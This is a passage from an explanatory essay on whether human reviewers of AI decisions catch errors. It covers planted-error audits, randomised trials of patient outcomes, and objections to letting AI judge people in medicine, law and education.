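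Some parts of the process, such as adding up progress scores, have right answers. If AI does this more reliably than a tired teacher, having the teacher redo the sums adds nothing. The team needs to spend its time on the choice between science and reading.

### Where the positions really part

Elrod and Green disagree mainly about what to assume when nobody has measured how well reviewers catch errors. She assumes that a signer with a duty will check, while he assumes that review fails until an institution proves otherwise. Audits with planted errors could settle this for a particular hospital or firm. If its signers caught 95% of serious errors, Green's demand for evidence would be largely met. If they missed two-thirds, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, it would be hard to argue that the existing duty is enough. The results may well differ between a law firm that opens every source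 and an insurer that allows one minute per denial.

Green and the supporters of AI deciding alone both want evidence, and may both accept a finding that a reviewer adds nothing. Green would then question whether the institution should use the software, while the others would remove the reviewer. To choose between them, researchers would have to follow real patients whose decisions came from a physician, from AI, or from AI with a physician's review, and count both the people who went without treatment and those who got the wrong treatment. Utah could learn much of this by assigning patients at random in its later phases, but it would need far more than 1,250 patients to detect rare harms.

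People who want AI kept out of some judgments have less reason to care about error rates. Schlegel's objection could be answered by evidence that judges who work from an AI draft change their minds as often as judges who write their own. Such evidence would not answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's objection, which concerns who may judge another person. The parents' part in an IEP does not depend on experimental results or a model's accuracy either, though Congress could remove it.
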